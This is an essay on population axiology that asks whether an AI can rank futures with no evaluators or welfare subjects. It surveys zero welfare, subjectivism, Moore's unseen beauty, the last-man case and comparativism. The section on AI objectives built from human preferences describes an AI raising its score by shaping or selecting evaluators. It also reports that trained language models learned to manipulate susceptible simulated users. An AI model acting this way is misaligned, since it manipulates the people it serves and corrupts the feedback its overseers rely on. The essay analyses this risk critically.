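# Can an AI coherently rank outcomes in which no one exists to evaluate them?

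## What is being ranked, and what would make the ranking coherent

Population axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. It covers questions from whether a couple should have another child to how bad human extinction would be. Philosophers disagree about whether the extreme case, an outcome with nobody in it, belongs in a ranking at all and, if so, where. The disagreement matters to any decision maker, human or artificial, whose options include a future without people.

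Suppose an AI system has to compare three futures for a planet. In the first, billions of people live good lives; in the second, the same people live in misery; in the third, the planet is lifeless. The first is easy to rank above the second because everyone is better off in it. The lifeless planet is harder to place. It seems to belong between the other two, but no one exists there who has lost a good life or escaped a miserable one. The AI could refuse to rank it, but it would still have to choose among the three, since letting events take their course is also a choice.

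### Outcomes, welfare and the zero level

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats an outcome roughly as a complete history of everything. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that the theory concerns everyone who ever lives, so the outcomes it ranks have to run from the remote past to the remote future.

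A planet on which life dies out next century and a planet on which life never began are therefore different outcomes, since the first includes all of human history. An AI acting now could bring about only an emptied future. Mogensen limits his inquiry to histories that share our past, and sets aside Schopenhauer's remark that it would have been better had life never appeared on Earth. No chooser could bring about a world with no one in it at any time, because a history in which an AI chooses contains at least that AI. Such a world is still the simpler test case, since it has no past lives that add value of their own.

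In Greaves's terms, a person's welfare level in an outcome is an index of how good or bad that outcome is for them. The relevant levels cover whole lives. The zero level is the lifetime welfare above which a life is worth living and below which it is not.

Saying what zero means is surprisingly hard. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that a good life is one that is better than nothing. The phrase makes sense for vinegar on chips: chips with vinegar beat plain chips. A whole life has no plain chips underneath it. Brown examines three common ways of filling the gap and finds a limit in each:

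- Zero could be the point at which existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. This presupposes that such comparisons have a meaning, which Brown himself doubts.
- Zero could be the point at which the good and bad in a life balance. Suppose, though, that pain counts double, so that a life's value is its pleasure minus twice its pain. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has value −4, and a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain has value −3. The life with more pleasure than pain, supposedly the good one, comes out worse.
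- Zero could be the value of an empty life, such as one spent entirely in a coma. This handles the case of double-weighted pain, but it does not suit people who think a life without any pleasure is bad, or theories that do not build a life's value out of good and bad parts.

Surveys have not settled the matter either. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected estimates of the point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. These estimates concern wellbeing at a given time rather than over a lifetime, but the difficulty is related. They range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82. The lowest came from asking people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life becomes worse than dying, and the highest from asking what level would make an extra year minimally acceptable. The same thirty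 extra years at level 7 are worth 60 points if the neutral point is 5 and 150 points if it is 2. An AI that set the neutral point too high could count a whole population's lives as bad when the people living them would call them worth having.

Wherever we set zero on the scale of wellbeing, it is a level that someone has. A person who never exists has no level, which Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, marks with Ω, "just a notational device". For two possible people, Ana and Ben, we can follow Broome and set zero at a life spent wholly in a coma.

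| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One good life | 5 | Ω |
| One good life and one life in a coma | 5 | 0 |
| Two lives in a coma | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | Ω | Ω |

If Ana lives well and Ben lies in a coma, Ben has a birth, a death and a welfare level of 0, but if only Ana ever exists, Ben has no welfare level at all. With Ana's welfare at 5, total welfare is 5 in both outcomes, while average welfare is 2.5 with Ben and 5 without him. Someone who ranks by totals will therefore call the outcomes equally good, and someone who ranks by averages will prefer the one without Ben. Writing 0 instead of Ω, the symbol for nonexistence, would erase this disagreement by making the two outcomes look identical. It would also represent a world with nobody in it as a world with two comatose people.

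### Who judges, and whose life is at stake

People play two easily confused roles in these comparisons. They are evaluators, who can judge one outcome better than another, and welfare subjects, whose lives can go well or badly for them. These roles have to be distinguished when an outcome has inhabitants other than people, or none at all.

A planet with only mice on it has welfare subjects, because mice suffer, but no evaluators, because mice don't compare histories of the world. Such a planet is plausible. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic could kill every human but would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because pathogens cross less easily between genetically distant species. Philosophers disagree about whether a mouse's pain counts as much as a similar human pain or somewhat less. On either view it counts, so an evaluator elsewhere has a basis for comparing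 one mouse planet with another.

A planet with only a non-sentient AI on it would reverse the arrangement, with judgement present and welfare absent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that this is possible in principle. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a capacity for a conception of the good, which is roughly the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is worth having, and argue that this capacity does not require feeling anything. They do not think current systems have it, and they doubt that a language model running for a few minutes could, since the capacity has to persist over time. Judging one outcome better than another plausibly requires less, so a system might be an evaluator while falling well short of what they call a person.

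The question mainly concerns the lifeless planet, which has neither evaluators nor welfare subjects. The mouse planet also has no evaluators, but an outside judge would find lives there that go well or badly.

In a table of welfare levels, the planet with only a non-sentient AI looks exactly like the lifeless one, since both are rows of Ω. Broome adopts the principle that two histories with the same people at the same levels of wellbeing are equally good. Since neither planet has any welfare subjects, this principle makes them equally good, however much the machine builds or discovers. One can resist that result by giving knowledge or beauty a value of its own. Greaves notes that most of the literature holds such values fixed, without denying them, in order to study welfare separately.

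### A world left to machines

A world left to machines is therefore empty only if the machines have no welfare, and it is fully empty if they also cannot judge outcomes. If they do have welfare, the world has unfamiliar inhabitants, and the ordinary questions about good and bad lives apply to them.

Philosophers disagree about which description would be right. Many accept sentientism, the view that a being matters morally if and only if it is sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes this view and points out that it would exclude a being that was conscious but had no good or bad feelings, because it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for that being. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans. For a sentientist, a planet of Vulcan machines would contain conscious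 experience but no welfare.

Welfare might also exist without consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), an overview of the debate, cites the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that major theories of wellbeing predict wellbeing in some existing AI systems even if those systems are not conscious. If they are right, we could know whether machines are conscious and still not know whether a machine-only world contains any welfare.

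McClelland describes a split between philosophers who hold that consciousness is a biological phenomenon and those who hold that the right computation would produce it in any material. Older survey figures in Transformer's *It’s time to take AI welfare seriously* also show disagreement: 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, and 67% of respondents from a scientific association for consciousness research said that machines definitely or probably could be. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for removing this doubt by building AI that is provably non-conscious. Such machines could protect what the paper calls "ultimate value" but never possess it. If the paper is right about where value lies, leaving the planet to them after the last human died would amount to leaving it empty. The paper concedes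 that the world it imagines is clearly not ours today.

McClelland proposes asking whether a machine has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is a more tractable question. A machine with no such states is not sentient, and we can know this without solving the problem of consciousness. If it does have them, we would still need to solve that problem to know whether it is sentient. The test could therefore show a sentientist that a machine-only world contains no welfare, but not that it contains any. For now, an AI comparing a machine-only future with the three futures above would have to allow for both possibilities.

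### Three tests of coherence

A ranking that includes the lifeless planet could be incoherent in more than one way, so it helps to have separate tests, called definedness, fit and guidance.

Definedness concerns whether there is a comparison to make at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example that the number four and the color blue cannot be compared for tastiness, because tastiness does not apply to either. Whether goodness likewise fails to apply to an empty world may depend on the respect in which one compares. "Better for Ana" could fail to apply to a world that never contains Ana, while "better overall" still applies to it.

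The test of fit is whether the comparison belongs to a transitive ranking together with the AI's other comparisons. In a transitive ranking, if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Broome takes this to be a matter of logic, though Greaves notes that the philosopher Larry Temkin has often presented his own view in terms of a betterness relation that violates it. An AI would fail the test if it ranked the good future above the lifeless planet, the lifeless planet above a middling populated future, and the middling future above the good one. The impossibility theorems also concern fit, since they prove that no ranking can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions.

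Fit does not require completeness. A ranking is complete if, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. Ranking jars of jam by price gives a complete ranking, but ranking careers by how good they are may not. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person can succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The careers then look incomparable (the encyclopedia's term is "incommensurable"), meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we cannot tell which, or that "better" is vague here.

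Saying that two things are incomparable is different from saying that the comparison is meaningless. Two careers may be incomparable, but each can still be assessed as a life to lead. Asking whether four tastes better than blue is meaningless because neither can be tasted. An AI that finds the lifeless planet incomparable with the good future has reached a verdict about how the two relate. If it finds the question meaningless, it has no verdict that could fit with its other verdicts.

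To provide guidance, a ranking must be one that an agent can act on without defeating its own aims. The career example shows how this can fail. A person picks music over law, later swaps into a slightly worse legal career, and then swaps into a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each swap looks permissible because the two careers involved are incomparable. She then pays to get her original musical career back, and ends up where she began with less money. An AI could swap between plans for the future in the same way, but once it had carried out a plan that emptied the planet, it might be unable to swap back.

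Saying that an outcome is better is different from saying that an AI ought to bring it about, and these tests cover only the first claim. Arguments in this field sometimes depend on how closely the two are linked. Broome describes a couple whose own interests are finely balanced and who decide, for some unimportant reason, not to have a child who would have had a good life. Few people would say they did wrong. Broome reasons that if adding the child would have made the world better, the couple left it less good than they could have, which would surely be wrong, other things being equal. He concludes that our intuition counts against any value in adding people for their own sake. Greaves does not accept that an obligation follows so directly. A moral theory can rank outcomes and still let people give extra weight to their own lives, or forbid certain means to a good end.

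Broome's inference therefore needs a premise about duty as well as one about value, and so does any inference from the AI's ranking to what it should do. An AI might be right to rank the lifeless planet above the planet of misery. But if the miserable billions already exist, the quickest way to bring about the lifeless planet is to kill them, and a person can reject that act without disputing the ranking.

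## Whether a judgement can apply to a world that contains no judge

An AI can rank the lifeless planet only if "better" and "worse" apply to it, and some philosophers have argued that they do not. On their view, things are good or bad only because someone values or disvalues them, so nothing in an empty world would be good or bad. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes the philosopher Don Mannison as saying that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, finds the same idea in Wilhelm Windelband, for whom value disappears along with will and feeling.

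The last step of this argument does not follow. An empty room contains no noise, but it is quieter than a room with a party in it. A planet with nothing good or bad on it might likewise be better than the planet of misery because it lacks the misery, whether or not its value should count as zero. The argument's starting point, that value depends on someone's valuing, is more plausible, but it leaves open whether that person must live in the world being judged or could judge it from elsewhere.

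### Judging from inside and judging from here

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is carbon whatever we think about it, but whose value of $1,000 seems to depend on us. On the lifeless planet, the diamond would still be carbon. It would have no local price because nobody there could buy it, but it would be worth $1,000 at today's prices on Earth. Either standard makes sense as long as we say which one we mean.

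Subjectivists, who hold that value comes from the attitudes of evaluators, have the same choice. Write U_w(x) for how far the evaluators in world w approve of outcome x, and @ for the actual world. One can judge an outcome from inside, by the attitudes its own inhabitants have:

V(x) = U_x(x)

One can also judge it from here, by the attitudes that actual evaluators have:

V(x) = U_@(x)

If x is an empty world, there is no U_x, because no one in x approves of anything. U_@ still exists, because we in the actual world have attitudes. Philosophers call a standard rigidified when it stays fixed to actual evaluators whichever world we apply it to. The sceptical argument works only against subjectivists who judge each world by the attitudes of those inside it.

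Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, defends the view from here without using the word "rigidify". For him, saying that something has intrinsic value amounts to saying that he approves of it, or would if he considered it. He tries this out on four claims that subjectivism might seem to rule out:

- Trilobites, which died out long before there were people, had intrinsic value.
- Complex life will still have value after every conscious organism has gone extinct.
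- If evolution had produced complex life but never consciousness, the world would have had value.
- If he had grown up caring nothing for wild nature, it would have had value all the same.

Elliot holds that he can approve of a trilobite without any causal contact with it, as long as he has some way of representing it to himself. He holds the same about a future he will not live to see and a world in which he never exists. He also considers a version of himself who is indifferent to nature, and he judges that version's values to be corrupt by the values he actually has.

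Elliot argues that even if value depends on his approval, a forest could be valuable in a world where he had never been born. The objection that nothing there would have value confuses whether he exists to make the judgement with whether he exists in the world being judged. When he considers a world without him, he applies the attitudes he actually has, and by those attitudes the forest is valuable. Similarly, we can say that a tree in an uninhabited world is forty metres tall, although no one there ever defined a metre.

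The reply seems right, but it does not pick out one ranking, because anyone can rigidify. In Elliot's example, Jill says that wild nature has intrinsic value and Jack says that it has none. On Elliot's theory, the two do not strictly contradict each other, because each reports a different set of attitudes. Jack can apply his attitudes to a world without people as consistently as Jill can apply hers, and they may rank the same two empty worlds in opposite orders. Rigidifying therefore meets the test of definedness, since there is now a comparison to make, but an AI built on this model would still need a way to settle whose attitudes to use.

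### What "intrinsic value" means

Part of the sceptical argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, separates three things that philosophers mean when they say something has intrinsic value:

- It is valuable as an end, and not merely as a means to something else.
- It is valuable solely because of its non-relational properties, meaning roughly those it has regardless of what else exists. A plant's rarity does not count, since it depends on how few others there are.
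- It is valuable independently of anyone's valuing it.

A person can value something as an end without thinking that its value is independent of its relations to other things or of people's attitudes. She may value an orchid as an end for its rarity, which is a relation, and also think that its value as an end comes entirely from people's attitudes. O'Neill says the common mistake is to confuse the source of value with its object. Subjectivists say that human attitudes are the source, but this does not determine what those attitudes must be directed at.

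His illustration is an emotivist, someone who thinks that moral statements express attitudes rather than state facts. She can judge a world without people, though she might seem the person least able to. She can cheer for the survival of rain forests after humanity's extinction, just as she can cheer for her great-grandchildren's freedom from poverty, and she can even cheer for the possible world in which humans never existed. Emotivism is a theory of what she is doing when she makes a moral judgement, and it doesn't restrict what she can make judgements about.

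Objectivism also does not settle whether a world without people has value. O'Neill cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who believed that there are moral facts but that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. A subjectivist may therefore value a world without people much more than an objectivist does.

A position between the two treats goodness like colour. O'Neill argues that grass in a country of blind people is still green if being green means that it would look green to an ideal observer in ideal conditions. Goodness might similarly be a tendency to win an ideal observer's approval. A forest on an empty planet could then be good even if no one ever approved of it, though we cannot explain what its goodness is without mentioning observers. O'Neill doubts that this view differs much from the subjectivism he attributes to Hume, since the two sides mainly disagree about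 which properties to call real. The disagreement matters little for ranking worlds, because on either account the observer may be outside the world being ranked.

### Worlds that no one will ever see

The best-known test of whether unseen things can have value began as a reply to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looked for anything good that was unconnected with human existence, or at least with some consciousness, and found nothing. People do call beauty objective, but he took them to mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist apart from every mind. He wrote that no one would think it rational to produce natural beauty that human beings could never contemplate.

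In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) thought it rational to aim to produce beauty even if no one could ever contemplate it. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds in which no human being ever has lived or could live. One contains whatever the reader most admires, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined so that nothing jars. The other is the ugliest possible world, "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that if we could achieve nothing better than beauty, we would have a duty to bring it about.

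Many readers share Moore's preference for the beautiful world, but it is hard to know what they are reacting to. Picturing that world is in a sense looking at it, and Moore fills the ugly one with things that are disgusting "to us". Readers might be responding to an imagined view of the two worlds, which the case is meant to exclude. This need not trouble a rigidifying subjectivist, who holds that we judge such worlds by our actual responses. It is a bigger problem for Moore, who wanted to show that the beauty is good apart from any effect on human feeling.

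Moore later gave up the view that unseen beauty can be good in itself. Lamb reports that even *Principia Ethica* describes the value of unseen beauty as negligible beside that of the consciousness of beauty. By 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be good in itself without some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless someone is experiencing something.

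Sidgwick and the later Moore can still compare the two worlds. If beauty and ugliness matter only to minds, and neither world has any minds in it, then neither world is better than the other in that respect, which is itself a judgement about the worlds. They disagree with the early Moore about which features of a world count, and they can do so only if evaluative terms apply to worlds without evaluators.

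In *The ethics of empty worlds*, Sorensen (2005) takes Moore's idea much further. His empty worlds contain nothing with a position in space or time, so they lack rocks and stars as well as people. He contends that some are still morally better than others, because they can differ in their laws of nature and in the abstract entities they contain. The argument draws on Moore's pluralism, the view that several different kinds of thing are good in themselves. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters has no reason to accept it, and Broome's principle about equal wellbeing implies that all of Sorensen's worlds are equally good. No AI will have to choose between these worlds, since it cannot change the laws of nature. But if Sorensen is right, the fact that two worlds are empty is not enough to show that they are equally good.

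### The last man

Moore's worlds are impossible to bring about, but in 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) proposed a case that someone could face. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system destroys every living thing he can, plant or animal, "but painlessly if you like". Nobody will be alive after he dies. Most people who hear the case think he acts wrongly.

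Routley intended the example as an objection to a principle he thought lay at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. As Lamb sets out the argument, if the principle is true, the last man's behaviour is permissible, but it is not permissible, so the principle is false. The 1973 paper does not mention intrinsic value, and Lamb finds that Routley first appealed explicitly to noninstrumental value in 1980, in a paper with Val Routley.

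The step from "he acts wrongly" to "the living planet is better than the dead one" therefore needs its own defence, which has to deal with several other explanations of the wrongness. The last man might be acting out of spite, so Routley also described a large final generation that cannot reproduce and clears the forests for respectable reasons, such as keeping people employed. He thought they would be acting badly too. His opponents might say that we react this way because animals die, which would make our reaction a judgement about welfare subjects. The Routleys later removed the animals from the example, leaving only plants.

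This does not rule out O'Neill's explanation. He thinks that caring about other living things for their own sake is part of a flourishing human life, so the last man's vandalism shows that he is living less well than a human being can. That would be a fault in him whether or not anyone can rank the planets he might leave behind. Some people also do not find the behaviour wrong, and Mannison asked what the Routleys could say to them, since the case rests on a reaction those people do not have.

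If we do share the reaction, and explain it by the value of what he destroys, then it matters when and where evaluators have to exist. If things have value only while someone exists to value them, all value ends with the last man's death, and a man who leaves a flourishing wilderness has done no better than one who leaves a wasteland. The Routleys concluded in 1980 that a valuer need exist only in some possible world, which may be neither the actual world nor the one being judged. They hoped to keep values linked to valuers without making the fate of the blue whale depend on what people happen to see on television.

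Merely possible valuers are too easy to find, since one might love wilderness and another a planet-sized car park. The Routleys knew this and said that the relevant valuer cannot be an arbitrary one, because the values concerned determine who it is. But then we have to know what is valuable before we can choose the valuer, so, as Lamb observes, the account relies on the valuable things rather than on the valuer. He also points out that actual people (Routley, Moore and their readers) make the judgement in each of these examples. The examples therefore fit the narrower view, roughly Elliot's, that value depends on actual valuers, and do not require the Routleys' looser one.

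Weber (2011), in *The Modal Last Man*, proposed a variant in which the last man is the only possible person, because every other possible world is empty of people. Weber thought that if the original last man acts wrongly, so does this one, even though no other possible person could give the trees their value. Lamb agreed in a comment that the act is wrong, but said he could judge it so only because he is an actual man considering the case. Weber conceded that we cannot help judging as someone, but kept what he called "a blunt objectivism".

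Weber's later paper, *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man* (2017), turns this exchange into a dilemma. An example that stays too close to human concerns cannot show that nature has value apart from them, but if it moves too far away, words such as "valuable" lose their meaning. Weber tries to resolve this with non-classical logic and impossible worlds. A decision maker can avoid the problem more simply, because anyone choosing between futures exists, and so do the people whose attitudes the choice draws on. A world with no possible valuers is therefore never among the options.

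The view that to be good is to be a fitting object of favour faces a related puzzle. The philosopher Krister Bykvist asked about states that by definition contain no one to do the favouring, such as one with happy egrets and no past, present or future agents. No one could bring about such a state on purpose, because that would take an agent. Orsi responds in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* that favouring can be contemplative, so we can approve of the egrets' world in thought even though nobody could act to produce it.

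### What the lifeless planet looks like from each position

Philosophers who accept that the comparison makes sense can still disagree about the result, even if they agree about the source of value. Objectivists think there is a fact about how good the lifeless planet is. One with Moore's early views would add that this fact depends partly on the planet's landscape, while one with Ross's views would say that the planet contains nothing good. A subjectivist who judges only from inside that world has no verdict, and one who judges it from our world has whatever verdict her attitudes supply.

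Others find value in living things that can neither feel nor judge. Rolston argues that a tree defends its own life, repairs its wounds and resists death, and that all this is good for the tree whether or not anyone is watching. He calls organisms without feelings "holders of value, although not the beholders of value". For Rolston, a planet covered in forest contains a great deal of value even though it is empty in the sense used here. This argument does not extend to a bare planet, which has no organisms for which anything could be good. O'Neill agrees that living things have goods of their own but denies that we must therefore promote those goods, since a gardener can know what is good for greenfly and still want to kill them.

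A stronger view ties all value to life, so that a lifeless world contains none. It does not revive the sceptical argument, because a world without value can still be ranked, as in the case of the empty room. Someone who holds this view can say that turning a forested planet into a bare one would be a loss, and that is a comparison of the two. To rule out the comparison, she would also have to claim that only worlds containing some value can be better or worse than others, and the idea that value belongs to living things does not support that claim.

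### An AI that scores futures by human preferences

Whether to judge a world from inside it or from here becomes a practical design question when an AI's objective consists of human preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known proposal of this kind in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that machines should have the sole objective of realising human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. His notion of preferences covers everything people might care about, however far in the future.

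An objective like this could still favour one empty planet over another even if no human being would benefit from either, because people can value things that don't benefit them. Whether anyone can benefit or lose by not existing is a separate question. Routley and Routley (1979), in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, examine a similar argument that values depend on people's preferences, preferences depend on people's interests, and so only human interests count. They deny that preferences depend on interests, since an environmentalist may work to save a wilderness she never expects to see. If we insist that she must have an "interest" in it, the word covers anything she values, and the conclusion shrinks to the platitude that values depend on what valuers value. Russell treats animals similarly. Their wellbeing enters the machine's objective because, and to the extent that,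 humans care about it.

The objective still has to specify whose preferences count and when. A fixed objective scores every future by the preferences people have now, so it is a numerical form of a rigidified standard. A tracking objective scores each future by the preferences of the people who live in it. Suppose only two people are alive today, Mira and Tom, and an AI can choose among four versions of the planet a century from now. Everyone rates outcomes from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater approval, and the AI averages the ratings.

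| The planet in a century | Mira now | Tom now | Fixed score | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, with two people | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Concrete, with two people raised to love it | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Forest, with nobody | 5 | 1 | 3 | no input |
| Bare rock, with nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | no input |

The fixed objective ranks all four futures, with the inhabited forest first, then the empty forest, the concrete and the bare rock. It distinguishes between the two empty planets because Mira and Tom do, and Mira would rather leave a forest than a rock. The tracking objective puts the concrete first but does not rank the empty planets, since no one is there to rate them. A programmer could fill the gaps with a default number, but that number would reflect only the programmer's view of an empty planet.

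The fixed objective has an awkward result too. It ranks an empty forest above a planet whose inhabitants are delighted with their lives, because it counts their delight only as far as Mira and Tom care about it. The ranking also depends on small differences in what people say today. If Mira had given the empty forest 2 instead of 5, its average would have been 1.5 and the concrete would have ranked higher. Most people have probably never considered such a choice, so their answers could easily vary with how it was described. A person can revise her standard, as Elliot did when he came to see some of his earlier values as corrupt, but an objective permanently fixed to one year's preferences would carry that year's mistakes into every later decision.

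Tracking avoids this fault but lets the AI raise scores by shaping the people who give them. The concrete planet scores 10 because the AI arranged for people to love it. The AI could also raise the score of the inhabited forest by choosing who is born. Suppose the two people there would rate it 10 and 4, which gives the average of 7. If the AI prevents the less satisfied one from ever existing, the average rises to 10, although the forest is no better and no one has changed their mind. Adding up the ratings instead would remove that incentive, but it would give the AI a reason to fill the planet with people who are easy to please.

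Researchers have studied the closely related case in which the same people remain but their preferences change. Russell suggests that social media systems built to maximise clicks have already shifted users towards preferences that are easier to predict. Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's preferences as something that an AI's actions can alter. They show that alignment methods which assume constant preferences can reward an AI for influencing those preferences. They compare eight ways of defining the objective, including scoring by a person's initial preferences and scoring each moment by the preferences held then. They find that each definition either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too averse to risk, and they suggest that there may be no straightforward solution.

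There is some experimental evidence that training can produce this sort of behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only about 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. Changing the feedback they received is very different from deciding who will be born, but the incentive has the same form as in the table. When the score depends on evaluators whom the AI can affect, the AI can raise it by changing the evaluators.

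A fixed objective does not completely avoid the tracking problem. Mira might want her descendants to have whatever they turn out to want, in which case her present preference refers to theirs. If there are no descendants, that wish doesn't apply to anything, and her rating of the empty planet has to come from something else she cares about, such as the forest or the end of human history.

Russell designs his machines to be uncertain about human preferences, but this only partly helps here. A machine unsure how much Mira minds an empty planet has a reason to ask her before acting, and to let her stop it. But it learns about human preferences from human behaviour, and a future without humans would provide no more of it. The machine could go on applying its last estimate of what people wanted, but if that estimate was wrong, no one would be left to correct it.

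## Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

An outside evaluator can compare the lifeless planet with the planet of misery, but she needs a reason to prefer one. An obvious reason to prefer the lifeless planet is that never existing would be better for the people who would otherwise be miserable. She might also prefer the planet of good lives to the lifeless one because existing is better for the people on it. Both reasons assume comparativism, the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

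Intuitions conflict about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Someone with a happy life may feel lucky to have been born, which suggests that existence is a benefit she might not have had. But *Better to Be Than Not to Be?* (Rabinowicz and Arrhenius, 2010) recalls an old joke that it would be better never to have been born, but hardly anyone has such luck. Freud called the joke nonsensical, because someone who is never born doesn't exist, so nothing can be good for them.

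### The argument against the comparison

Suppose Peggy has a good life in world A and never exists in world B. Parfit and Broome both reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose A is better for Peggy than B.
2. Then B is worse for Peggy than A, because "worse" is the reverse of "better".
3. If B is worse for Peggy than A, then B would be worse for her if B were the actual world.
4. But if B were the actual world there would be no Peggy, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists.
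5. So A is not better for Peggy than B.

If we exchange "better" and "worse", the same argument implies that never existing would not have been better for a person, however terrible her life is. That is harder to believe than the conclusion about Peggy, so we have reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

Rabinowicz and Arrhenius find the mistake in step 3. They take "better for" to relate three things: two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, but a person is concrete. The relation can therefore hold in world A, where Peggy and both states of affairs exist, but not in world B, where she does not exist. We can truly say in A that B is worse for Peggy than A, but it does not follow that B would be worse for her if it came about. Similarly, Peggy may prefer A to B, but she would not have that preference if she had never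 been born.

Peggy has no welfare level in B, so this reply leaves open what the comparison consists in. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, point out that one thing is taller than another only if both have a height, and they think "better for" works similarly. Melinda Roberts, who accepts comparativism, assigns people who never exist a welfare level of zero. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius reject this because someone who never exists has no welfare level, only Broome's Ω.

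Rabinowicz and Arrhenius propose instead imagining a guardian angel who chooses solely for Peggy's sake. The angel would create her if her life would be good and would not create her if it would be wretched, without needing to assign a welfare level to her nonexistence. On their account, A is better for Peggy than B if and only if one ought to prefer A to B for her sake. They concede that this could be circular, since preferring something for Peggy's sake may just mean preferring it because it is better for her. The proposal is also more convincing about misery than about happiness, because it is easy to see why the angel would spare Peggy a wretched life but less clear why she should want Peggy to exist at all, even if her life would be good.

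In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) raise a different objection. While we are still deciding whether to create a child whose life would be awful, the angel's preference makes it better for the child never to exist. Once we have irrevocably decided against creating him, there is no child, so on this account his nonexistence is no longer better for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find it very peculiar that the decision could have this effect. It would mean that someone who kept a planet lifeless to spare its possible inhabitants could not truly say afterwards that the outcome was better for any of them.

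Their own solution rejects part of step 4. They argue that we can talk sensibly about the children Admiral Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. If a hypothetical son would have had a great life, then never existing is worse for him, even though he has no level of welfare. But it is unclear who "him" refers to. Bykvist and Campbell raise this problem for the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who also thinks that things can be worse for merely possible people. They imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition and an utterly miserable life. If no one had created Tommy, he would not have been around in any sense. Perhaps some abstract possibility would have been there instead, but that is not a flesh-and-blood child, so what is better for it is not thereby better for Tommy.

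### Comparing lives instead of people

Greaves and Cusbert (2022), in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, argue that the case against comparativism would also rule out comparisons that both sides accept. Imagine Connie, who doesn't exist but could have. Her welfare would be 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Comparativists and their opponents agree that the first world is better for her. Suppose that such a comparison can be true only where Connie exists, and that its truth does not vary between worlds. Since Connie does not exist in our world, the comparison is not true here, so it isn't true anywhere, including in the two worlds where she lives. The same reasoning applies to anyone who might not have existed. No world would then be better than any other for any of us, which is absurd.

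Even someone who rejects comparativism must therefore give up one of these two assumptions. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius accept that the comparison can be true in some worlds but not in others. Greaves and Cusbert instead deny that the person must exist for the comparison to be true, because some statements about a person can be true even if that person doesn't exist. For example, if Tom had never existed, Ameena's house would have been free of Tom, and it would be odd to deny this on the grounds that he didn't exist.

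Their explanation is that "A is better for Peggy than B" looks like a statement about Peggy and two worlds but is more fundamentally a comparison of two lives. A life, in their sense, is a way that things could go for someone. If we write l(A) for how things go for Peggy in A, and l(B) for how they go for her in B, the statement means:

l(A) ≻ l(B)

Here ≻ means "is a better life than". Lives in this sense are properties, and they exist whether or not anyone has them. Never existing is also a way things could have gone for Peggy, which Greaves and Cusbert call a null life. The comparison is between lives and doesn't include Peggy herself, so it can be true even in a world without her. This removes the difficulty with step 4 and avoids the peculiar change after a decision that troubled Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve.

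The analysis shows that comparativism is coherent, but not that it is true. A comparativist ranks the null life below good lives and above bad ones, while an opponent can say that it is incomparable with both. Greaves and Cusbert treat this disagreement as a question about value that metaphysics cannot answer, and they lean towards different answers. An opponent can argue that one life is better for a person than another only if it gives her more welfare, and that a null life gives her no level of welfare to compare. Greaves and Cusbert reply that this begs the question, because a comparativist already holds either that "better for" does not always require two welfare levels or that someone who never exists can have a welfare level of zero.

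### Good for a person without being better for her

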